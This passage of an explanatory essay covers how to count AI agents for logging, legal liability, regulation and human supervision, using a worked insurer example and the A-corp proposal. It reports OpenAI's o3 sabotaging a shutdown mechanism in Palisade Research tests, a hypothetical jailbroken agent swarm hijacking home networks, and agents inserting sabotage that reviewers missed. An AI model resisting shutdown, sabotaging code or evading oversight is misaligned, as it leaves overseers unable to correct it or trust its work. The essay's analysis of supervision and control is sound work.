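| Sessions | Count runs that are not subagents | 4 (runs 1, 4, 5 and 8) |
| Prompt versions | List the different prompts | 5 (M1, M2, H1, P1, I1) |
| Runs | Count all lines | 10 |

Without the edit at 09:18, there would be four prompt versions but still ten runs. The travel role doesn't appear because no travel claim arrived, so the insurer needs a separate list to know that it has three roles. The insurer can also use the start and end times to calculate that at most five instances run at once, first at 09:21 (runs 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8), and that the ten runs total 112 minutes, or almost 1.9 agent-hours.

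The links are easy to lose and hard to reconstruct. Without them, the retry would look like a fourth claim, and run 9 could belong to any of the three sessions open at 09:26. Nobody could then be sure whether the motor manager or the home manager was responsible for it.

A total can also change after the day is over. If the "retry of" link reached the log an hour late, the number of claims would fall from four to three, although nothing had happened in the fleet. Case proves more generally that adding to the history of a set of records can join groups that were previously separate, so an identifier scheme that passed an audit can later fail it. A report should therefore state when its figures were extracted from the log.

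### Signs of faulty records

Shared credentials are probably the most common fault. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the secret codes that give programs access to a service. Only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. If all the insurer's agents used one key, the claims database would log 11,520 runs as one user. A typical sign is a key that opens both motor and travel policies, or one in use in two places at once.

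Subagents become orphans when they lose the link to their session or keep running after it has ended. In the log, the first kind has a parent identifier that appears nowhere else, and the second has an end time later than its parent's. If 1% of the day's 7,680 subagents lost their links, a program that treated every run without a parent as a session would count 3,917 sessions instead of 3,840.

The opposite error is to miss subagents. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for the widely used website system Drupal, describes a tag that is identical for an agent's calls and its subagents' calls, so counting distinct tags would miss every subagent. The proposal adds that such tags follow an undocumented convention with no owner, and that the developers had introduced a new one that no existing monitoring tool could read. An operator can catch the undercount by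 comparing the log with what it knows about the fleet. At the insurer, the log should contain three runs for every session.

Counts also go wrong when software reuses identifiers. If the insurer numbered its sessions from 1 again each midnight, a count of distinct numbers over thirty days would give about 3,840 instead of 115,200. Reuse shows up in the records when a new run starts with the identifier of a run that has ended. Two overlapping runs with the same identifier are more worrying, because they may mean that someone has copied an agent along with its credentials.

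Retries can cause double counting in two ways. First, the software may send the same log entry twice because the first attempt seemed to fail. Both copies have the same run identifier, so the insurer can remove the duplicate. Second, the software may retry a whole session, which gets a new identifier, so the insurer needs the link to identify it as a retry. If 5% of sessions crashed once and the links were missing, the insurer would count 4,032 claims. When a session crashes and another starts for the same policy within a minute, the second is probably a retry.

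An identifier can stay active after its agent is gone if the software never records an end. The obvious sign is a session that stays open for many hours without a model call. The software can close such a session and record the reason as "presumed lost", along with the time of the last call. Leftover credentials also need attention because they can still be used to open policies. Microsoft now automatically cleans up related entries when someone deletes an agent's identity. The insurer should still keep the old identifier in its log, or it will no longer be able to trace the agent's past actions to anyone.

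### Traceability, privacy and cost

Detailed records make it easier to trace an agent's actions, but they also reveal more about the people it works for. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked logs to identify which agents are worth targeting. Attackers who knew which websites an agent often visits would also know where to plant malicious instructions. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the record linking an agent to a person, and disclose it only when needed.

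The insurer can calculate every total above from random identifiers, versions and times, without any claimant's name or messages. The messages are the sensitive part of the records, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* require software that can record prompts and replies to let operators turn that recording off, partly for privacy reasons.

The records take little storage. If each run needs a one-kilobyte record, the insurer's 11,520 daily runs add about 12 megabytes a day, or 4.2 gigabytes a year. Full transcripts would take far more. Engineers have the harder job of passing identifiers through every program that handles a claim, and of keeping this working as those programs change.

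How much detail is worth keeping depends on what the agents can do. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think that IDs are most justified where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people, and the insurer's agents do both. They also point out that records can be kept for different lengths of time, just as financial institutions must keep some records for set periods. The insurer could keep its run records for years but store the link between sessions and claimants in a separate table that fewer people can read and that is deleted earlier. After the deletion, the insurer could still show that it opened 3,840 sessions on a given day, but not find the one in which an agent promised a particular claimant a hire car. The deletion date should therefore fall after the deadline for disputing a claim.

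## Counting agents to assign responsibility

When a claimant complains about a broken promise, the insurer can use its records to trace the session to the motor role and the manager responsible for it. This works because one company runs all the agents and keeps the log. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several companies' agents work together and nobody has a full record.

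In 2030, someone lets the Claude app speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service based on GPT-7. Small Qwen models probe the router and nearby access points, and the household's Alexa coordinates with the others. Three months later, the FBI explains that the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen instances, which ended long ago, had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service that claims its AIs only pass on users' data. An AI identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

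The Claudes in the story are one actor if we count all copies of a model together, 18 if we count each instance separately, and 19 if the unclaimed build is not among those 18. Counting by product gives five AI actors in total (Claude, GPT-7, Qwen, Alexa and MeshBoost). A court cannot tell from any of these numbers whom to hold responsible. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs both to link each action to a human (thin identity) and to divide the AIs according to their goals (thick identity).

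### Thin identity

Thin identity is the link from an AI's action to a responsible human or organisation. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. A court needs this link to know whose conduct to examine for carelessness, but the link doesn't itself make anyone liable.

Even finding the person responsible requires telling AIs apart. Suppose a stranger got one instance of GPT-7 to ignore its safety rules and told it to hijack home networks. GPT-7 started fifteen Qwen instances, which tricked a homeowner's Claude instance into approving a connection. If the records showed only that "Claude" had approved it, investigators would suspect the homeowner. People also have a reason to hide their link to the AIs they run, because they risk liability for what those AIs do. Starting an instance under a false name is far easier than stealing a person's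 identity.

Thin identity doesn't depend on the total number of agents. The insurer may have 20 sessions open or 200, as long as each one can be traced to a manager. Runs that can't be traced to anyone, for example because a subagent has lost the link to its session, are the ones worth counting.

### Thick identity

Thick identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues think it is necessary because holding humans liable often won't prevent harm. The responsible person may be abroad, dead or bankrupt. Even a careful person can't foresee everything an agent will do, and checking every step would cost more than the agent saves.

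Arbel and colleagues give the example of a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law may hold Walmart liable if, for instance, it could easily have screened him out. But the law also punishes the employee, who knows his own plans and can prevent the murder by not committing it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to penalize AI agents in a similar way, by taking away resources they need for their goals if they cause harm. For this to work, agents only have to behave as if they had goals and change their behavior when the consequences change. They don't have to be conscious or fear punishment.

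The penalty also has to reach the right agent. Suppose that Anna and Betty are identical twins, and that Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. Suppose instead that each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. To deter the twins, the law must treat them as two agents in the first case, but in the second it must treat them as one and punish both for what either does. A Brazilian court faced a similar problem in a paternity case. A DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins was the father and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

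The same reasoning applies to the insurer's sessions. Suppose one of them misleads a claimant to close her claim quickly. If its only goal is to close that claim, a penalty on later sessions does not interfere with that goal. But if all the sessions behave as if they wanted the fleet to close as many claims as possible, a penalty on any part of the fleet could affect what each session does.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between themselves and their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research's experiments on whether models resist being shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said that no other copy existed. But changing a few words in a prompt can affect a model's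 behaviour for many reasons, so these results don't establish the boundary between one set of goals and another.

### Six obstacles

Arbel and colleagues define an agent by how coherently it pursues goals, which is a behavioural version of the psychological criteria for one AI individual. They list six obstacles to finding such agents:

- Swarms: one instance can start many others, and it is hard to tell whether they have one set of goals or several.
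- Coordination across models: Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen instances can work towards one goal, so an agent's boundaries need not follow those of a model or a company.
- Gradual replacement: an agent's weights, prompt and context can all change over time, with no obvious point at which it becomes a new agent.
- Rapid creation and destruction: some instances last seconds and others years, which makes it difficult to find one rule for both.
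- Copying: a copy may receive only the weights, or also the prompt and the whole conversation, and so may share only some of the original's goals.
- Limits of observation: nobody can reliably read goals from a model's weights, and instances with different goals may behave alike.

The limits of observation are the most serious obstacle for a court, because they would remain even if philosophers agreed on how to divide agents. The insurer's log can record each run's model, prompt and role, but not its goals.

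### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal body within which AIs would have reasons to sort themselves into coherent groups. They call it an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans own it and AIs run it. It would work as follows:

1. A human sets up the A-corp. A public registry records its owners and gives it a unique number, and a change of owner takes effect only when the registry records it.
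2. The A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its assets pay for harm it causes, and its owners normally lose no more than their stake.
3. The owner gives an AI manager the A-corp's private key, a secret code for signing its actions.
4. The manager issues digital certificates, called tokens, that let other AIs do specific things. One copy of Claude might be able to inspect network settings without changing them, while another could spend up to $100.
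5. An AI acting for the A-corp presents its token, and the other party checks it against the registry. A transaction that the token doesn't cover fails, like a card payment above the card's limit.
6. The law treats every action with a valid token as the A-corp's own. The A-corp can't argue that a subagent exceeded its orders, because the law doesn't recognise the subagent as a separate actor.

After an accident, investigators could trace the token back through each delegation to the private key, and from there to the A-corp and its owners. They wouldn't need to decide whether two instances were the same agent. Web browsers already use similar certificates to check that a website is genuine.

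Counting agents would then mean counting registered A-corps. If the insurer registered one for each role, the registry would list three at both 3 a.m. and noon, however many sessions were running. A session that copied itself would need another token but not another A-corp. Like the number of roles, the number of A-corps doesn't show how large the fleet is.

The registry also wouldn't always lead to the person who could have prevented the harm. If the insurer owned the motor A-corp, the registry would lead to the insurer and its shareholders. The motor manager, who decides the agents' instructions, would appear only in the insurer's records.

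Some harmful actions would also carry no token. In the home-network story, the AIs got into other networks by entering default passwords, which routers accept without a token. Investigators might be able to trace a payment to MeshBoost but not the intrusion. Arbel and colleagues want to make registration compulsory for AI agents that take economically significant actions, and to make businesses check their tokens. These rules would help more when an agent deals with a bank or a shop than when it breaks into the router of someone who never agreed to deal with it.

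### Would an A-corp pursue coherent goals?

So far, the A-corp provides only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues argue that it would also produce thick identity, because each A-corp would come to pursue a coherent set of goals. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. AI agents pursue goals and respond to costs.
2. They need resources for any goal, above all computing power.
3. They hold these resources through A-corps, and the law can seize them.
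4. An AI manager that shares control with AIs whose goals differ from its own risks losing the resources, so it gives wide permissions only to AIs that share its goals.
5. A-corps whose managers choose badly run out of money, so those that survive are the coherent ones.

A fine on a surviving A-corp would then make it harder for the AIs in charge to achieve their goals, which would give them a reason to obey the law.

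Suppose one Claude thread holds the key to an A-corp's money and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul. Another thread, with instructions to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access to the money. The first thread could let the second book only a car to the airport, then give it more freedom if it proves reliable. The second thread has a reason to accept these limits, because it can't book anything without an A-corp's resources. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a company whose founders choose partners who share their vision and give ordinary employees limited authority.

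There is good evidence that agents respond to consequences within a task, since they already switch to another tool when one is slow or fails. Arbel and colleagues have also built a public simulation in which language models react to changing legal penalties. But a lawsuit can take months, and the insurer's sessions last half an hour. An agent whose only goal is to close one claim has no reason to protect the A-corp's ability to pay for computing power next year. The argument therefore works best for agents with long-term goals.

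Whether agents would hold their resources through A-corps depends on enforcement. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because some agents would lie about their identity and some customers would prefer anonymity. They argue that an AI that secretly copied its weights to another computer would struggle to buy the computing power to run them, because sellers would prefer registered customers with whom they could make enforceable contracts. Sellers' preferences wouldn't stop an AI that steals computing power.

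Human owners can also withdraw an A-corp's profits or close it, so its assets may not be available for the AI's own goals. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners might let a successful AI manager spend some of the money as a kind of salary. If the insurer instead withdrew everything beyond the A-corp's running costs, most fines would hurt the insurer rather than the AI manager, and the A-corp would work mainly by putting pressure on humans.

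An AI manager can share control wisely only if it can judge other AIs' goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that it could examine its own goals and infer that an exact copy has the same ones. But if each copy wants to be the one that helps the user, the copies will compete for the A-corp's money even though their goals match. Giving subagents narrow permissions limits the damage, but they may still have different goals, and the law can't punish them separately. The Walmart problem then recurs inside the A-corp, with an AI manager in place of the human one. An AI might monitor its subagents more cheaply than a human could, but the article includes no measurements of this.

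Competition may eliminate A-corps that waste their resources, but it also rewards those that cause harm without getting caught. Because competition works through repeated failure, it offers little protection against an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would give AIs a lawful way to pursue their goals and make their wealth visible. A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to stop a rogue one. These are reasons to think a catastrophe is less likely, but seizing an A-corp's assets would not undo one.

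### Many bodies with little money

An owner could also weaken the system by splitting a business into many A-corps. If owners risk only their stake, the expected penalty for an A-corp is:

expected penalty = probability of detection × the harm or the A-corp's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a business with $1 million in assets can gain $50,000 by causing $200,000 of harm, and detection is certain. If the business is a single A-corp, it pays $200,000 and loses money overall. If it consists of 100 A-corps with $10,000 each, the one responsible loses its $10,000, which covers only 5% of the victim's loss, and the business keeps a profit of $40,000. The number of registered bodies has also risen from one to 100, although the same AIs are doing the same work.

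Arbel and colleagues think registration and funding costs would discourage this, and that too many A-corps would make a business hard to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay from their own assets, for example when they have underfunded the company. Arbel and colleagues urge courts to have little tolerance for such schemes.

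Courts have not always been willing to do this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York case that the article cites, a man had split a taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. After one cab hit a pedestrian, the state's highest court held that thin funding alone did not make the owner personally liable. A public register of owners would at least let a regulator see that 100 A-corps belonged to one person, but the law would still need a minimum level of funding or a rule for treating those A-corps as one business.

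Arbel and colleagues also say they will answer the worry that criminals could escape by switching identities, but they don't do so in their section on objections. An AI that abandoned a heavily fined A-corp and continued through another would avoid much of the penalty.

### Why thin identity may be enough

Many lawyers think that responsibility should stay with the people who develop, deploy and use AI. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, holds that the law's key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. California's AB 316 takes this approach. According to Srinivasan's blog post on multi-agent systems, since January 2026 the law has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. An opinion article in Argentina's iProfesional, *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?*,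 adds that a victim needs someone to claim against, and that operators should document and check their systems more carefully as the systems become more autonomous.

Humans can also change many agents at once. If the insurer's motor sessions mislead claimants, one prompt edit may correct every later session, so fining the insurer can work even if nobody knows which sessions share goals. Arbel and colleagues reply that liability does not deter people from harm they could not practicably have prevented. But if the insurer had to pay for all the harm its agents caused, it would have a reason not to use them for tasks where the expected harm exceeded the savings, even if it could not foresee any particular error.

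Thin identity is harder to establish when agents from different companies work together. Srinivasan describes a chain in which company X's agent passes a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's. No human chose this combination, and legal doctrines fit it badly. The rules on defective components assume a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. An employer's liability for an employee requires that someone authorised the work. Joint liability requires evidence of what each company contributed, which may not exist if nobody logged the handovers.

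Srinivasan proposes compulsory logs of every handover, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and rules for dividing liability. One possible rule would presume that the delegating agent's developer is mainly responsible. None of this requires dividing AIs by their goals. If one of the insurer's agents asked a repair firm's agent for an estimate, and that agent consulted a third company's pricing agent, a court would have to examine the same three companies, whether this happened once or 200 times.

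O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, takes a position between these views and would give AI agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights. One of his reasons is that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was a legal wrong. To apply the same rule to an AI's principal, a court must be able to find that the AI broke a duty. He notes that courts may then need to decide when several instances of the same or similar models count as one actor, but he doesn't propose a test. Even a system in which only humans pay could therefore need a way to count agents.

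Thin identity is enough for the insurer because its sessions own nothing, last half an hour and follow instructions that a manager can change. The case for thick identity is stronger for an agent that runs for years, controls its own money and has an owner whom the courts can't reach.

### What present laws count

AI laws generally count systems, models, companies or incidents. The table compares two laws with a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in May 2026.

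| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | What it counts | Effect of going from 20 to 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | AI systems, general-purpose models, serious incidents | No new system or model |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Models, critical safety incidents, violations | No new model or developer |
| Argentina's company bill | Automated companies and those who run them | Companies | No new company |

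The EU AI Act treats an AI system much like a product. A provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under the provider's own name, and a deployer uses it. The Act requires registration for most high-risk systems, but a provider doesn't register each running copy. The insurer's three roles might be one system or three, depending on how their designers built them and for what purpose, and that count stays the same when the number of running copies changes at midday.

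SB 53 requires developers to assess and reduce the risk that a model will escape human control. Arbel and colleagues object that it doesn't specify how to attribute an escape when a system has millions of instances or starts subagents. This omission matters little for deciding who pays, because the duties belong to the developer, but it could affect how many incidents the developer must report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. If 200 instances did this in the same way, it's unclear from the definition whether the developer should report one incident or 200.

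Argentina's bill would create a category of "automated company", defined in the text quoted by MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* as a company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for ordinary operations. The company would be liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* reports an official's example, in which a newspaper hires a company that consists of an algorithm for writing articles.

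The number of these companies wouldn't show how many agents they ran. In La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*, Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, imagines an Argentina with 50 million Argentines and 50 million AI agents that pay taxes there. Under his bill, all 50 million agents could belong to a single company.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, supports the bill's aim but criticises its lack of digital keys, a registry and disclosure of owners. The bill would require an automated company to include "Automatizada" in its name, but a victim might still be unable to find out which company's agents caused the harm. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial and political system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that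 AI agents are entering that system anyway, and that registration would let the law control them.

Reports differ on how much human involvement the original bill required. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* states that each company would need a human administrator. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the text allowed AI agents to serve as directors. In August, the governing party's Senate leader said the party wanted to require responsible humans, which would strengthen thin identity. The bill was still under discussion when the article appeared.

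### One violation or 200?

One company can break the same rule many times, so the number of wrongdoers doesn't determine the number of violations. Suppose an error in the motor prompt makes 200 sessions wrongly tell claimants that their policies don't cover a hire car. In an ordinary claim for compensation, each claimant can try to recover her own loss, whether the insurer made one mistake or 200. The number of mistakes matters more for fines, which many laws set per violation.

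SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, such as failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. An error in 200 sessions therefore doesn't automatically create 200 violations. The EU AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover, and authorities consider the number of people affected in setting them. An error in 200 sessions could therefore lead to a larger fine than an error in one, without the fine being multiplied by 200.

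American courts have decided similar questions about other repeated acts by looking at what each statute penalises:

- In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), a man had failed to file five annual reports on time, covering 272 foreign bank accounts in total. The government wanted to fine him $10,000 for each account, or $2.72 million. The Supreme Court counted late reports instead, which made the maximum $50,000.
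- In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about misleading encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted the people who had heard the false statements rather than the statements themselves.
- In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company broke a privacy law each time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without valid consent. In 2024, the state legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans.

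Suppose that the insurer's 200 sessions involved 195 claimants, because five people had two claims each, and that every session repeated the error three times. A fine of $2,500 per violation would then give these totals:

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| Using the faulty prompt | 1 | $2,500 |
| Misleading a person | 195 | $487,500 |
| Mishandling a claim | 200 | $500,000 |
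| Making a false statement | 600 | $1,500,000 |

A court would have to choose among these totals by reading the statute. For a law against misleading consumers, *Jayhill* supports a total of 195. The number of agents wouldn't affect any of these totals, so the insurer would owe the same amount if a single instance had handled all 200 claims and made all 600 statements.

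## Counting agents to plan and limit supervision

If an error in the motor prompt can mislead 200 claimants at once, the insurer needs someone to notice it early. To plan that supervision, the insurer needs four counts.

| What the insurer wants to know | What to count | The insurer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| What its agents are authorised to do | Roles | 3 |
| How many people must be on duty | Sessions open at the peak | 200 |
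| What to draw a review sample from | Sessions started | 3,840 a day |
| How much of the work anyone checked | Sessions reviewed ÷ sessions started | Depends on what "reviewed" means |

The insurer can use the peak to calculate how many staff it needs only if it also knows how many sessions one person can supervise. Researchers who study people controlling several robots call this number fan-out.

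### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a robot that travels in whatever direction its user chooses until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long the user can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the user needs to get it going again. The share of the user's time that one robot takes up is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

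fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot that the user is attending to while the others run alone.

Suppose each of the insurer's 30-minute sessions needs one minute of a supervisor's attention, for example to approve a payment. The session runs unsupervised for the other 29 minutes, so fan-out is 29 ÷ 1 + 1 = 30.

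Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two times affect each other. Someone with more robots has more to remember about each, so every interaction takes more effort. They also note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, if the insurer's claimants took longer to reply and sessions lasted an hour, fan-out would rise to 60, but 400 sessions would be open at midday instead of 200. Each supervisor would handle twice as many agents, but the same people would still approve 400 payments an hour.

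An operator can also measure fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. In a trial, the insurer could keep adding sessions to a supervisor's load until the number of correctly settled claims per hour levels off.

### Waiting and failing to notice

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention. It may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle, or because the operator has lost awareness of the situation and hasn't noticed the problem:

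fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In a test of this, 12 people, most with military or pilot training, each supervised four simulated drones. Each person completed two 30-minute runs, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. In the harder run, including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped the operator.

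Even the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, produced the 36% drop. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users focused so much on improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed their attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that a more helpful dashboard doesn't always let one person supervise more agents.

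At the insurer, an average wait of 36 seconds per session would lower fan-out from 30 to about 19. The wait matters less for a claim than for a drone approaching a danger zone, as long as the session does nothing harmful while it waits.

IEEE Spectrum reports on a study in which people commanding swarms of drones were most often overloaded when they had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were available for launch. Adams, one of the researchers, concluded that the number of robots may contribute less to overload than earlier theories suggested. This fits the insurer's case, where the work depends on how many sessions need a decision and how hard the decisions are.

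### Staffing the insurer's day

With a fan-out of 30, the 200 sessions open at midday need 200 ÷ 30 = 6.7 people if everyone is busy every minute. If the insurer plans for people to be busy 80% of the time, it needs 8.3 people, which rounds up to nine. The 20 sessions open in the quiet hours need one person.

Staffing for the daily average of 80 sessions would require 80 ÷ 30 ÷ 0.8 = 3.3 people, rounded up to four. At midday, they could provide at most 240 minutes of attention an hour, while the sessions require 400. Over the eight busy hours, 1,280 claims, a third of the day's total, would not get their minute of attention.

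Seven people would seem to be enough at midday, but requests for attention don't arrive evenly. *SARC* (2026), which sets out a framework for governing AI agents, treats these requests as a queue. If they arrive at random at a rate of λ per minute, and each of c people can resolve μ per minute, then

average wait = probability that everyone is busy ÷ (cμ − λ)

A standard result from queueing theory, the Erlang C formula, gives the probability. The insurer's sessions make 6.67 requests a minute in the busy hours and 0.67 in the quiet hours. If each takes one minute on average, with random variation, the waits are as follows:

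| Time | People on duty | Share of time occupied | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hours | 7 | 95% | 2 min 35 s |
| Busy hours | 8 | 83% | 24 s |
| Busy hours | 9 | 74% | 8 s |
| Busy hours | 10 | 67% | 3 s |
| Quiet hours | 1 | 67% | 2 min |
| Quiet hours | 2 | 33% | 8 s |

The one supervisor at night is as busy as each of the ten at midday, but a request waits 40 times as long at night because no colleague can take it when the supervisor is occupied. One night supervisor is therefore enough if two-minute waits are acceptable and someone covers breaks.

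Nine people at midday may also be too few. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The insurer would need ten people to stay below that level.

If the insurer required two minutes of attention per session instead of one, it would need at least 13.3 people at midday. Because each request uses staff time, *SARC* ties the rule for which actions agents must refer to a human to the number of people available. If nobody can answer within a set time, the framework treats the action as denied. The opposite default would let payments through without approval whenever the supervisors were overloaded.

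### People supervising several AI agents

The insurer's fan-out of 30 depends on the assumed minute per session. Programmers who supervise coding agents manage far fewer. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding sessions at once. Three was the most common number, and each participant's maximum was between three and eight, although one also described sending small, separate tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud. Sessions with a question or an error often waited unnoticed, much like the drones. Programmers quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) also describe running three to eight agents or projects in parallel.

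Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that plans the work, summarises each session and shows which need attention. They gave 16 developers six programming tasks to complete in 20 minutes with the dashboard, and another six to complete without it.

| Measure | Without the dashboard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

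However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control of the agents, and the experiment did not require them to review or merge the code. The 4.0 is therefore the number of agents they felt able to keep running, which may be higher than the number whose work they could check properly.

People could not check everything at this scale. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3, so it would take six to nine people to read one agent's output as it appears. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code.

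Fan-out differs between 3 and 30 largely because the work differs. At a fan-out of 3, an agent can run alone for only twice as long as each intervention takes, say ten minutes for every five. A programmer returning to a session has to remember what the agent was doing and understand the new code, whereas the insurer's supervisor is assumed to need only a minute to approve a payment. The insurer should time real approvals before relying on that assumption. If approvals took three minutes, fan-out would be 10 and the insurer would need 20 people at midday, even at full occupancy.

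Supervising agents may also be more tiring than a calculation in minutes suggests. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 US workers. According to ITPro, those whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little. The survey can't show how much of this the oversight caused, since those jobs may also be more demanding in other ways.

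### How much work has anyone reviewed?

Approving payments catches only errors that show up in a payment request. To find others, the insurer can review a random sample of finished sessions. It should draw the sample from the 3,840 sessions started that day, because a sample of those open at one moment would contain too many long ones. Reviewing a 5% sample (192 sessions) at five minutes per session takes 16 hours of staff time.

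A sample of this size is good for estimating how often a common mistake occurs, but it will probably miss a rare one. If four of the day's sessions carried out forbidden actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. To raise that chance to 95%, the insurer would have to review about 53% of all sessions. It therefore makes sense to supplement the random sample with software that scans every session and passes suspicious ones to people.

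Suppose the software scans all 3,840 sessions and flags 60, and people read those 60 plus the 192 in the sample, with no overlap. The insurer could report that it reviewed 100% or 6.6% of sessions, depending on whether the software's scan counts. If people read only the main instance's transcript in each session, they saw 252 of the day's 11,520 runs, or 2.2%. A useful report gives the software's share and the human share separately and states whether reviewers saw the subagents' work. At Anthropic, people see only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its monitor flags.

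The report should also distinguish reviews before an action from reviews after it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human is not a meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change or receive the wrong evidence. Someone who reads a session the next morning may find a mistaken payment after the money has gone, in time only to prevent the next one.

People can also approve actions in advance without really reviewing them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. When people must approve every action, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that repeated requests can tire them until they approve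 by reflex.

Even a careful review can miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. Participants ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied substantially. The share of sessions reviewed therefore measures only how much reviewing was done. To estimate how many errors the reviews catch, the insurer could add sessions with known errors to the sample. If reviewers found six in ten of these, reviewing a 5% random sample would catch only about 3% of similar errors in the fleet.

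Systems that seem equally good can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. If those were shares of the insurer's daily sessions, the first system would require 1,505 reviews and the second 1,137.

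### Limits on the number of agents

Operators already cap how far their systems can grow. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP03 Implement agent-specific scaling policies and capacity planning* recommends low maximums for agents in development, to control costs, and high ones in production, so that sudden demand doesn't slow the service. It also recommends reviewing peak use every month. A cap can also stop accidents, such as an orchestrator starting dozens of subagents for a simple question.

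The number of agents is a much weaker limit on how much work people have to supervise, because the operator decides where one agent ends and the next begins. The table shows how the insurer could meet three such limits at midday while handling the same 400 claims an hour.

| Limit | Change that meets it on paper | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions open at once | Each session handles two claims side by side | 200 claims are still in progress |
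| Two subagents per session | Work that needs four subagents is split between two sessions | Four subagents still work on the claim |
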